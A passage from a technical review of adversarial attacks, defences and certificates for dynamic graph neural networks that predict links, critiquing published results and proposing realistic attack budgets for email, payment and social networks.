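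T-SPEAR's choice of events made little difference to DySAT, which scored 14.5 on the course data and 79.0 on the Bitcoin ratings with random false events, and 14.3 and 78.8 with T-SPEAR's. The paper attributes the attack's strength against TGN and JODIE to their memories, but TGAT, which has no memory, also lost more to T-SPEAR than to random events on both networks. The attack's advantage over random events may instead depend on whether a model reads individual events or snapshots. A random false link seems to harm snapshot models about as much as an especially implausible one.

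A snapshot keeps a link as long as one event behind it remains, so the deletions in LoReTTA and the High-Impact Attack would often have no effect on links between people in regular contact. The insertions would still have an effect, but Chen, Wang and Xu's filter against one-off links would remove most of LoReTTA's insertions, because each one joins two nodes that had never interacted.

Memory freezing is probably the least useful attack against snapshot models. GC-LSTM comes closest to TGN because its convolution mixes each node's state with those of its neighbours, so a group of nodes could in principle keep one another's states from changing. But a GC-LSTM that takes ten snapshots as input computes its states from those ten alone, so a fake link has no effect once it drops out of that window. In DyGCN, each node's recurrent state depends on the current links and its own past state, so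 its neighbours cannot directly keep it frozen. EvolveGCN-O has no per-node state to freeze.

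## Which snapshot models fail most, and training them to resist, 2024 to 2026

Sharma and colleagues attacked three snapshot models and found that EvolveGCN-O lost far more of its ROC-AUC than GC-LSTM did on every network. Budi and Amagasa found the same gap in 2026 with their own attack, TIDGA, and proposed an explanation.

### Weighting the early and stable snapshots

TIDGA starts from TD-PGD, the gradient search that assigns each possible edit a number between 0 and 1 and keeps the numbers within a budget. TIDGA also multiplies each update by a weight for the snapshot:

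$$s_t\leftarrow s_t+\eta\,\frac{W(t)}{\bar W}\,\nabla_{s_t}\mathcal L,\qquad W(t)=\underbrace{\frac{T-t}{T}\,e^{-\lambda t}}_{\alpha(t)}\times\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}J(E_t,E_{t+k})}_{\beta(t)}$$

Here s_t holds the numbers for snapshot t, η is the step size, W̄ is the average weight and E_t is the set of links in snapshot t. J is the Jaccard similarity, the number of links that two snapshots share divided by the number that appear in either. The factor α gives more weight to early snapshots, and β gives more weight to snapshots whose links persist through the next K = 3 snapshots.

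In the email example, with K = 1, consecutive weeks share three of the five links that appear in either, so β is 0.6 every week and makes no difference. α is 0.68 in week 1, 0.41 in week 2 and 0.19 in week 3. In the earlier example of a greedy attack, the gradient for adding Ana–Eva had a magnitude of 0.05 in week 1 and 0.12 in week 3. Weighting by α changes these to 0.034 and 0.022, so the week 1 edit gets the larger update, even though the week 3 edit lowers the probability of Ana–Dev further, to 0.55 rather than 0.71.

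β is a single number for a whole snapshot, so a false link between strangers gets the same boost as the deletion of a long-standing contact. It also looks ahead. For week 3 it requires the links of week 4, which Ana hasn't seen.

Budi and Amagasa used the same three networks as Sharma and colleagues, total budgets of 5 to 50 edits, and four random seeds. On the company email network, 50 edits lowered EvolveGCN-O's ROC-AUC by 60.1% and GC-LSTM's by 15.8%, compared with 19.3% and 2.1% for greedy TGA. If the models started near the clean scores that Sharma and colleagues report for this network, 0.74 and 0.81, EvolveGCN-O ended near 0.30, which is worse than chance, and GC-LSTM ended near 0.68, which is still usable.

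The weighting itself helped in only one of the six combinations of model and network, EvolveGCN-O on the company emails. On the student messages, TIDGA and TD-PGD did about equally well against that model. On Reddit, TIDGA did 0.6 to 1.8 points worse than TD-PGD against EvolveGCN-O, and against GC-LSTM it caused a drop of 3.2%, compared with 6.5% for TD-PGD.

Even for the one success, the p-value of 0.0000305 overstates the evidence. It equals 2/2¹⁶, the smallest value a two-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test can give for 16 pairs, so TIDGA evidently won all 16 comparisons (four budgets times four seeds). But runs that share a seed aren't independent, and with four independent pairs the smallest possible p-value is 2/2⁴, or 0.125.

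On the student messages, both gradient searches also did less damage to EvolveGCN-O with 20 edits than with 10, which Budi and Amagasa attribute to local optima. The drops measured with 20 edits therefore understate the damage the best 20 edits would do.

### How an early edit could matter

Budi and Amagasa argue that early edits accumulate influence as EvolveGCN-O's weights evolve, but the equations that Pareja and colleagues published rule this out in a trained model. Early edits would have to accumulate influence in some other way.

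Retraining is one possibility, because training uses every snapshot. Budi and Amagasa call their attack poisoning, but their algorithm only searches for edits and returns an edited history, without retraining a model. The set-up they follow is also an evasion attack.

The random baseline is slight evidence for retraining. Fifty random edits lowered EvolveGCN-O's ROC-AUC on the company emails by 9.6%. If the edits were spread evenly over the 12 input snapshots, only about four would fall in the last one, which has some 1,700 links. Four random edits shouldn't lower the score that much for a model that only reads the last snapshot, unless it is extremely fragile.

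The placement of the edits also conflicts with the published equations for EvolveGCN-O. About half of TIDGA's edits on the company emails fell in early snapshots, but under those equations early snapshots don't affect a trained EvolveGCN-O's output, so their gradient is zero. The figure showing the placement isn't labeled with a model, so it may describe GC-LSTM. If it describes EvolveGCN-O, the implementation must let early snapshots affect the output in some way that the equations don't.

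If the equations do hold, the weighting could still have helped EvolveGCN-O by accident, through the step size. The search uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales each entry's gradient by its own recent size, with a learning rate of 10. A first step therefore moves an entry by about 10, although only values between 0 and 1 are valid. In the company network, α gives the last input snapshot about 0.08 times the average weight, which would shrink that step to about 0.8. Finer steps in the only snapshot that counts might find better edits. (This assumes that the weight acts after Adam's rescaling, which would otherwise cancel it.)

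The ablation is consistent with this. With α alone, the drop was 60.6%, slightly more than with the full weight. With β alone, it was 54.5%, about the same as TD-PGD's 54.0%. Running TD-PGD with a smaller learning rate would test the idea directly. Making the same edits with and without retraining would test the accumulation explanation.

### Why EvolveGCN-O might fall further anyway

The equations suggest a simpler reason for the gap, which is that EvolveGCN-O predicts from a graph convolution on the last snapshot, so earlier snapshots don't dilute a late edit. GC-LSTM combines the last snapshot with a state built from all the earlier ones, and its gates can give the new input little weight, so a longer history can protect it in a way that it can't protect EvolveGCN-O.

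Sharma and colleagues suggest instead that EvolveGCN's lower complexity makes it more sensitive to changes in the input. The two explanations are hard to separate here because the simpler model is also the one that doesn't use past information.

Attacks that don't use the model's gradients show a much less consistent gap. In *Dynamic Graph Information Bottleneck*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024) removed one of five types of link from three networks and measured how much each model's performance fell. The table gives the relative drop in ROC-AUC, calculated from the paper's scores. GCRN applies graph convolution and then a GRU, so it is closer to GC-LSTM than EvolveGCN is. The paper's description of EvolveGCN doesn't specify the version.

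| Network | EvolveGCN | GCRN | DySAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-authors (COLLAB) | 12% | 16% | 14% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 31% | 20% | 16% |
| Online course (ACT) | 15% | 16% | 15% |

EvolveGCN did much worse than the others only on Yelp. Elsewhere, it seems to be weak only against attackers who can choose the edits that hurt it most. This evidence gives operators little reason to avoid EvolveGCN if they are worried about missing data, but it does give them reason if they are worried about an insider who has the model's parameters.

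### Training on attacked histories

Adversarial training prepares a model for edits by attacking it while it learns. With θ for the model's parameters, S for the true history, Ŝ for the edited one and b for the budget, it solves

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{|\hat S-S|\le b}\;\mathcal L(\theta,\hat S)$$

The inner maximisation searches for the graph edits that most damage the current model, and the outer minimisation adjusts the model's parameters to reduce their effect. On a fixed citation graph, this approach had recovered most of the accuracy lost to Xu and colleagues' attack.

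*Adversarial Attack and Defense on Discrete Time Dynamic Graphs* (2024), published in an IEEE journal, applies adversarial training to snapshot models. In the inner step of training, an attack uses changes in gradients over time to disturb the network's natural evolution. In tests on two real networks, the defended model performed comparably to an ordinary one on clean data and significantly better on attacked data.

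Adversarial training assumes an attacker who knows the model, which is the right assumption for a worst-case defence, but it prepares the model for one particular search. The paper's defence uses the same idea as its attack, so good results against that attack wouldn't guarantee protection from a different one. A harder test would run several white-box searches against the finished model, including TD-PGD with a large step budget.

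The main drawback of adversarial training is the extra computation. If the inner search used TD-PGD with its usual 50 steps, each parameter update would need 51 gradient calculations instead of one.

A model's structure also limits what it can learn from adversarial training. For EvolveGCN-O, the inner search would find useful gradients only in the last snapshot of each training example, so the model would train only against edits to that snapshot. That is enough for evasion attacks, but it wouldn't prepare the model for records altered before training.

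### Limiting what a link can pass on

*Dynamic Graph Information Bottleneck* changes the model instead of showing it attacks. The information bottleneck is a principle for learning a summary Z of the input that keeps what helps to predict the answer and discards the rest. For a history D and future links Y, the method, DGIB, minimises

$$-I(Y;Z)+\beta\,I(D;Z)$$

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, and β now sets the price of keeping information from the history. Neither term is computable exactly on a network, so Yuan and colleagues minimise bounds on them.

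The model turns attention scores into probabilities and uses them to sample which neighbours, in the present and past snapshots, contribute to each node's vector. Training penalises probabilities that stray from a neutral starting distribution and node vectors that carry too much detail. A false link between Ana and Eva would therefore influence Ana's vector strongly only if similar links had improved predictions enough during training to outweigh the penalty.

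When Yuan and colleagues compressed each snapshot separately, their model predicted the next training graph well but did much worse on later ones. They then added another term that keeps the summaries of different snapshots in agreement.

The targeted attack was Nettack, applied to each snapshot with one to four edits per target node. It used a graph attention network as the stand-in model for choosing edits. The table gives ROC-AUC for DySAT, for GIB (an earlier information bottleneck for fixed graphs) and for the version of DGIB that did best against Nettack. In the poisoning test, Nettack edited the whole dataset, so those scores also reflect edited test data.

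| Network | Model | Clean | Evasion, 2 edits | Evasion, 4 edits | Poisoning, 4 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLLAB | DySAT | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| | GIB | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| | DGIB | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Yelp | DySAT | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| | GIB | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| | DGIB | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| ACT | DySAT | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
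| | GIB | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| | DGIB | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.62 |

DGIB usually has the highest score, but in most rows with four edits, it and the other models score close to chance. The exception is evasion on ACT, where DGIB still scored 0.78. Another version of DGIB, with a different neutral starting distribution, scored only 0.67 there, and a defender would have to choose between the two versions before knowing the attack.

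DGIB beats DySAT on clean data in two of the three networks, but within DGIB, greater robustness comes with lower clean accuracy. Yuan and colleagues varied the strength of the compression on COLLAB. The strongest compression gave a ROC-AUC of 0.84 on clean data and 0.78 under two-edit evasion, the weakest gave 0.93 and 0.67, and the setting they chose gave 0.92 and 0.73. Someone who expected attacks every day might well prefer the strongest compression.

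Removing parts of the model one at a time shows how much each contributes to its protection. Without neighbour sampling, the clean score on COLLAB rose by 1.1 points and the evasion score fell by 4.6. Without the compression of node vectors, the two scores fell by 5.9 and 7.7 points. Without the agreement between snapshots, the part designed specifically for dynamic networks, they fell by 0.7 and 1.4 points.

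The attacker in these tests knew nothing about DGIB. Nettack also treated each snapshot separately, without searching for the one in which an edit would do the most harm, whereas TGA and TD-PGD do search for it. The figures above don't measure how well DGIB would resist those two attacks.

### Longer memory and swapped surroundings

The same group then designed *DG-Mamba* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) for longer histories. They replaced the sequence part of the model with a state space model, a recurrent layer whose linear state update takes little computation on long sequences. The links between snapshots help determine how that state changes. A separate training term reduces redundancy in the learned structure while keeping it informative.

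The non-targeted tests used random attacks on links and node features. *DG-Mamba* beat the other models in most cases, while DGIB was slightly better in a few. Yuan and colleagues attribute DGIB's failures to its assumption that each step depends only on recent ones, which makes it lose long-range patterns that could outweigh noise. That is plausible for random noise, which has no pattern. But a deliberate attacker could plant a consistent false pattern over many snapshots, and a model with a longer memory would be exposed to more of it.

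*Rationalizing and Augmenting Dynamic Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2025) presents DyAug, a training method that can be added to existing models. DyAug tries to separate the part of the network that causes a prediction, called the rationale, from its surroundings. During training it swaps in surroundings from other places, other times or both, so that the model learns not to depend on them. In predicting a link between Ana and Dev, for example, the rationale might be their weekly emails to each other, and the surroundings might be Chloe and Eva's activity.

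Across six datasets and three underlying models, DyAug raised clean performance by 0.9% to 3.1% and performance under targeted and non-targeted attacks by 6.2% to 12.2%. Unlike DGIB's compression, it seems to involve no trade-off, but its approach protects best against edits to the surroundings. Ana's most useful deletion is her own link with Dev. That link is probably part of the rationale, and swapping surroundings doesn't restore it.

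### An attacker who has read the defence paper

A defence can look strong because it has not been attacked properly. On one stream of timed edges, T-SHIELD recovered most of the performance lost to the attack it was built for, but it increased the damage from a later attack. Tests usually attack a clean network and then apply the defence to the result, so the attacker cannot adapt to the defence.

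*RGDM* (2026), a defence for fixed graphs, generates synthetic graph structures and adds them to the training data. One of its tests uses a more realistic attacker, who knows about the defence and edits the combined graph after the synthetic structures have been added. The defence still improved the model trained on that graph. *RGDM* claims robustness only to the tested attacks at one fixed budget and does not guarantee it against every white-box attack.

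A similar test for DGIB would give the attacker the trained parameters. Because the model samples neighbours at random, a single gradient would be noisy, so the attacker should average gradients over many samples before choosing an edit. The attacker should also be free to choose which snapshot to edit. For DyAug, the attacker could directly target the links that the method treats as the rationale.

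### Certificates

A certificate proves that no set of edits within a given budget can change a prediction. One way to get one is to divide the links into many groups, make a separate prediction from each group, and take a vote. If each edit can affect only one group and 60 of 100 groups predict that Ana and Dev will have a link, nine edits can at worst reduce the vote to 51 against 49, so the prediction stands.

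*AGNNCert* (2025) classifies nodes and graphs in fixed graph data by dividing each graph into subgraphs and voting over their predictions. It certified some predictions against up to 200 arbitrary edits in node classification and 25 in graph classification. Using more subgraphs raised the number of edits it could tolerate but lowered its accuracy on clean data.

That trade-off would be severe for link prediction on snapshots. The company email network has about 1,700 links per snapshot, so splitting them into 100 groups would leave each predictor with 17 links among 167 people. Reddit has far more links in total, but its average community has only about two per snapshot, so nearly every group would contain no links from either of the two communities being tested.

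*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) offers a certificate for link prediction in knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples such as (Paris, capital of, France). It samples random subgraphs, keeping each triple with probability p, and takes a vote. If a share p_A of the subgraphs supports the prediction, the stated number of edits it can withstand is

$$\Delta^*=\left|\frac{\log\big(p_A/(1-p_A)\big)}{2\,|\log(1-p)|}\right|$$

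With p = 0.1 and p_A = 0.99, this gives 21 triples, "regardless of adversary strategy". That is too many, because if an attacker adds just seven triples, only 0.9⁷, or 48%, of the subgraphs contain none of them. A model that changes its answer whenever a subgraph contains any of the seven would change the result of the vote, and the published argument doesn't rule out such a model.

The number of triples an attacker can safely be allowed to add is found by counting the subgraphs the attacker hasn't touched. After Δ additions, at least a share (1 − p)^Δ × p_A of the subgraphs still supports the prediction, and this share stays above one half for up to six additions. The same count would apply to a dynamic network if each link in each snapshot were treated as a triple, though the predictor would again have to work from a tenth of the history.

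*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) covers attacks that change the labels of training nodes rather than the links. It extends to some changing networks, for example by adding new nodes after training or summing the snapshots into one, but leaves networks whose links change often to future work. Summing the snapshots would discard the order of the links, which dynamic link predictors are designed to use.

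## How large the permitted edits are in real networks

A defence or certificate protects against up to some number of edits, so its value depends on how many edits an attacker could make. The published budgets are hard to compare because "ten edits", "2%" and "30%" measure different things. They become comparable when expressed as a share of existing links or as a share of the links that change anyway between snapshots.

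One unit converts into the other if the operator knows the network's turnover. Suppose every snapshot has E links and a share r of them survives into the next. Then (1 − r)E links disappear and as many new ones appear, which makes 2(1 − r)E changes. A budget equal to a share s of the links is therefore a share

$$\varepsilon=\frac{s}{2(1-r)}$$

of the natural change. In the email example, three of week 2's four links survive into week 3, so r is 0.75, and one edit is 25% of the links and 50% of the change. A budget of 2% of the links is only 1% of the change in a network that replaces all its links every time. It is 10% where nine links in ten survive, and 100% where 99 in 100 do.

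The share of natural change is always at least half the share of links. The "at least" figures in the table use this minimum because most of the papers don't report turnover.

| Attack | Data | Edits allowed | Compared with | Share of existing links | Share of natural change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGA | DNC emails | 10 per target | one average person's links | 810% | at least 400% |
| TGA | Enron emails | 10 per target | one average person's links | 450% | at least 220% |
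| TGA | Linux list | 10 per target | one average person's links | 130% | at least 60% |
| TGA | Company emails | 10 per target | one average person's links | 36% | at least 18% |
| Black-box, 2020 | Haggle | 19 per snapshot | whole snapshot | 2% | at least 1% |
| Black-box, 2020 | Voles | 3 per snapshot | whole snapshot | 2% | at least 1% |
| Black-box, 2025 | Haggle | 751 additions and 751 deletions per snapshot | whole snapshot | 66% added, up to 66% deleted | at least 33% |
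| Black-box, 2025 | Internet routers | 1,000 additions and 1,000 deletions per snapshot | whole snapshot | 8% added, up to 8% deleted | about 54%, additions only |
| TD-PGD, ε = 0.5 | any | varies by snapshot | links at the two target nodes | up to 100% | 50% |
| T-SPEAR | Wikipedia edits | 47,000 additions | all events | 30% | – |
| LoReTTA | Wikipedia edits | 33,000 deletions and 33,000 additions | training events | 30% deleted, 30% added | – |

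### Ten edits for whom?

Chen and colleagues say they set the limit at ten edits to keep the changes disguised, but they don't test whether this limit hides them. In the DNC emails, the average person has 1.24 links. That leaves only one or two links to delete in a snapshot, so nearly all of the ten edits would have to add new contacts, and a person who wrote to one colleague would now be writing to nine or ten.

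The table probably makes the edits look somewhat smaller than they are. The best-connected company employee has a degree of 240 but only 150 possible partners, so the degrees seem to count sent and received links separately. TGA edits only the links sent by the target link's sender, and the shares would be about twice as large if they were measured against sent links alone.

However, many of the targets were much better connected than average. For the best-connected person in each network, ten edits equal 4% of that person's links at the company, 5% at the DNC, 4% at Enron and 1.4% on the Linux list. The success rates for the highest-degree links therefore come from attacks with a modest budget. None of the three groups of targets is a random sample of ordinary links, which would be needed to estimate the risk to an ordinary user.

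### Two percent of what?

Fan and colleagues' 2% limit comes to about 19 edits per input graph on Haggle, 14 on a network of conference contacts and three on the vole network. Each step of the attack uses two edits, so the attack can take only one step on the average vole graph.

One swap per graph, ten across the whole history, was evidently enough to nearly halve F1. The paper also reports a 37.9% fall on the vole graphs with a budget of 1%. But 1% of the average vole graph is 1.5 edits, less than one step. Either the code rounds up or the graphs differ a lot in size, and in both cases the true share exceeds the stated 1% for some graphs.

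Li and colleagues also set the limit at 2%, but of all possible pairs of nodes, with a maximum of 1,000 actions. Haggle has 274 devices and about 37,500 pairs, so the limit is 751 actions. This is about 6% of the 12,584 "average edges" that the paper lists, but that total seems to cover all 11 graphs in a sequence, so a single snapshot probably has about 1,144 links. The earlier paper's count for the same data gives even fewer, about 940.

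At up to 20 edits per action, a full attempt can make 15,020 edits, compared with about 190 under the 2020 limit.

If the attacker chose pairs at random, most of the deletions would do nothing, because only 3% of Haggle's pairs have a link. A full random attempt would add about 720 links to each snapshot and remove about 23, so the snapshot would grow by roughly 60%. An agent that learned to target linked pairs could instead remove two-thirds of the real links. The reported scores may come from earlier in an attempt, but the paper doesn't give the number of actions.

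The change-based budget of Sharma and colleagues can also be large, even if it counts only the changes at the target nodes. The company email network has about 1,700 links per snapshot among 167 people, or about 20 per person. If half of a target pair's 40 links were replaced at each step, 40 links would change (20 removed and 20 added). An ε of 0.5 would then allow 20 edits per snapshot, or 240 over the 12 input snapshots, compared with ten for TGA.

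### Adding, withholding and back-dating

Ana can add a link by sending one email. At the company, 151 people exchanged 72,200 emails in 242 days, so ten extra emails are about five days' worth for an average employee. At Enron, they are about a month's worth. The extra volume would therefore be hard to notice, though ten new correspondents at once might stand out.

To delete a link, Ana has to avoid writing to Dev for the whole interval, which is three months in the Enron and Linux data. She can't remove an email she has already sent from Dev's mailbox or from her employer's archive. If links are directed, she also can't control whether Dev writes to her.

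In the one attack that Chen and colleagues traced step by step, the greedy search, which takes less computation, mostly deleted links, while the exhaustive search mostly added them. Deleting links is harder for an outsider than adding them.

An outsider who can't write to the records can't change past snapshots, so they have to start early. If the model predicts an Enron link from two snapshots, the outsider would have to start six months ahead. Using the full change-based budget would require starting 36 weeks ahead on the company emails and about three years ahead on Reddit.

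An attack can still work if it starts late. When Fan and colleagues let their agent edit only the six most recent of ten graphs, it did considerable damage, though less than when it could edit all ten. Against a trained EvolveGCN-O, an attacker does not need to edit any snapshot before the last one.

Planning ahead also requires guessing what everyone else will do. Dai and colleagues designed memory freezing to avoid this difficulty. How serious it is depends on the predictor. DDNE computes Ana's probabilities from her own links, so she needs to foresee only her own mail, whereas for GC-LSTM she would have to foresee the mail of everyone within several links of her.

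T-SPEAR needs the complete event stream before it can insert fake events, and the attack in *LoReTTA* also deletes past events. Both therefore suit an attacker who can rewrite the log. With T-SPEAR's budget, the average Wikipedia user in the data would gain about six fake edits on top of 19 real ones.

An attacker also controls only some of the accounts. TGA fits this limit well because all its additions are messages from a single sender. The 2020 black-box attack fits it poorly. It draws its deletions from the 30% of nodes with the most links and its additions from the 30% with the fewest, which on Haggle means two groups of 82 devices. To be able to add any link within a group of 82, an attacker would need to control at least 81 of the devices, since it must control at least one device in every pair. To be able to delete any link in the other group by not sending messages, it would need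 to control all 82. In the vole network, it is unclear who the attacker would be.

These experiments all changed recorded datasets. Chen and colleagues present their Ethereum study as a check on practicality, but it used downloaded transactions from 2016, and nobody sent a real transfer to hide another. *Spear and Shield* motivates its attack with a hypothetical adversary who injects transactions so that a model mistakes fraud for legitimate business. The tests measure how a model reacts to a changed record, not whether a person could have produced that record in time.

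### When an edit changes the right answer

An edit is a disguise if it misleads the model without changing how likely the link is. But if Ana really does stop writing to Dev for a month, it is not a mistake for the predictor to lower its estimate.

Researchers usually assume that a small number of edits leaves a node's true class unchanged. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) examined this assumption for node classification on fixed graphs. A person can look at an edited image and check that its class hasn't changed, but nobody can do this by eye for a large graph. Most nodes in real networks also have few links, so even a few edits can disconnect a node from all its neighbours.

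Preserving the degree distribution does not help either. Gosch and colleagues point out that an attacker can rewire an entire graph by repeatedly swapping the endpoints of two links without changing that distribution, so the result would pass Nettack's test.

Their remedy is to compare the model with a reference classifier that stands in for the truth. They define two cases, both for nodes that the model classifies correctly before the edits:

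- The graph is adversarial if the edits change the model's answer but not the reference's.
- The model is over-robust if the edits change the reference's answer but not the model's.

The reference comes from artificial graphs generated with known probabilities. Two nodes are linked with probability p if they share a class and q if they don't, and each node also has features that give some evidence of its class. The best possible classifier picks the more likely class given the links and features. When links are rare and p is larger than q, each neighbour multiplies the odds of its own class by about p/q. Ignoring features, the most likely class of a node with two neighbours of its own class changes once the attacker adds three neighbours of the other class.

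For most nodes, the right answer had changed in a large fraction of the graphs that common budgets allow. Every graph neural network tested was over-robust, meaning that it kept predictions even where the right answer had changed, and this accounted for a considerable part of the robustness that standard tests record. Similar patterns appeared on real graphs, where the reference for the right answer is necessarily less certain.

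The definitions carry over to dynamic link prediction if the best possible forecast replaces the likeliest class. Suppose half of all pairs are regular contacts, who write in 80% of weeks, and half are occasional ones, who write in 20%. Ana and Dev wrote in two of the last three weeks. That makes them regular contacts with odds of 4 to 1, and the best forecast for week 4 is

$$\tfrac45\times0.8+\tfrac15\times0.2=0.68$$

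If Ana deletes the contact in week 3, the odds reverse and the correct forecast, given the record, falls to 0.32, below the 0.5 threshold. An ordinary test would count a model that still predicts the link as robust, although its prediction does not reflect the deletion. Adding an Ana–Eva contact in week 3, by contrast, has no bearing on Ana and Dev in this example, so a model that drops their link because of it is making an error.

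The size of the effect doesn't carry over, because the measurements are of node classification in fixed graphs, and nobody knows the true odds in a real email network. An exception is the internet data that Li and colleagues used, where the best forecast is probably to predict every link that appears in any of the ten input graphs. That rule would accept all 1,000 links the attacker added, since they appear in all ten graphs, and its F1 would fall from about 0.96 to 0.93. If all 1,000 deletions also removed real links, F1 would fall to 0.89.

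The best forecast would thus lose 0.03 to 0.07 at the full budget. Under the full attack, DyGCN lost 0.04, ASTGCN 0.03 and HTGN 0.10. The first two losses are no larger than an ideal forecaster would suffer from the same kind of edits, so they are weak evidence of a flaw in either model. HTGN does seem to have a flaw, since it lost more than an ideal forecaster would.

Link prediction has an advantage over node classification here because the next snapshot shows the correct answer. But the experiments use the recorded next snapshot however the attacker changes the history. In a real network, Eva might answer Ana's decoy email and a correspondence might follow, making the false link a true one by week 4. This problem also affects defences, because adversarial training with a budget large enough to change the correct answer teaches a model to ignore real endings and beginnings of links.

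### Budgets that an outsider could meet

The 30% budgets and the 2025 black-box limit suit only an attacker with write access to the operator's records. For other attackers, a defensible budget limits edits per account and per snapshot, allows them only from the current snapshot onward, and keeps them within the range an operator would expect from the account's history. The figures below are judgements, and a researcher who has each account's history can replace them with the account's normal variation.

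In an email network, the attacker owns one mailbox and may add recipients or withhold mail. A test should report separately the runs in which the attacker withholds mail from the target partner, since those remove direct evidence of the link. A tenth of the account's usual number of contacts, with a minimum of one, seems a reasonable limit. That allows three new recipients per snapshot for an average employee of the manufacturing company, and one for an average person in the DNC or Enron data.

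With two snapshots of history, this rule allows six additions at the company and two in the other networks. In the additions-only test on the most likely links, successful attacks needed an average of 5.0 additions at the company, 5.3 at the DNC and 6.0 at Enron. Many of the company's links would therefore still be open to attack, while most of the DNC and Enron links would probably withstand it. For the person with 718 links on the Linux list, the same rule allows 72 edits per snapshot, so the usual limit of ten is too strict in that case.

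On a payment network with a public ledger, the budget should allow no deletions or back-dating. Each added transfer costs a fee, plus the sum sent unless the attacker also owns the receiving address. New addresses don't help against a model with a fixed set of nodes. For an ordinary user, one extra transfer per month from each address the attacker already controls seems a fair limit, and for a business with hundreds of counterparties, a higher limit seems fair. With one extra transfer per month, the input to a predictor that uses two months of data would contain two decoys per address. In the 2020 version of the Ethereum test, a successful attack took an average of 4.6 edits, some of which may have been deletions.

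Users of a social platform can usually add and remove their own links, but unfollowing someone today doesn't change the snapshot the platform stored last month. The number of accounts an attacker controls matters more than the number of edits per account, because one person can run several accounts. For social platforms, the edit limit should be an established account's normal link turnover multiplied by the number of accounts the attacker plausibly holds.

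The permitted edits can be very small, as in Reddit's hyperlink network. Anyone allowed to post in a community can add a link from it to another, but only a moderator can remove other people's links. The average community has about two links per snapshot, so adding even one per snapshot is a visible change. Against EvolveGCN-O, only the last of those additions would affect the prediction, so the most informative test of that model would add a single link in the final snapshot.
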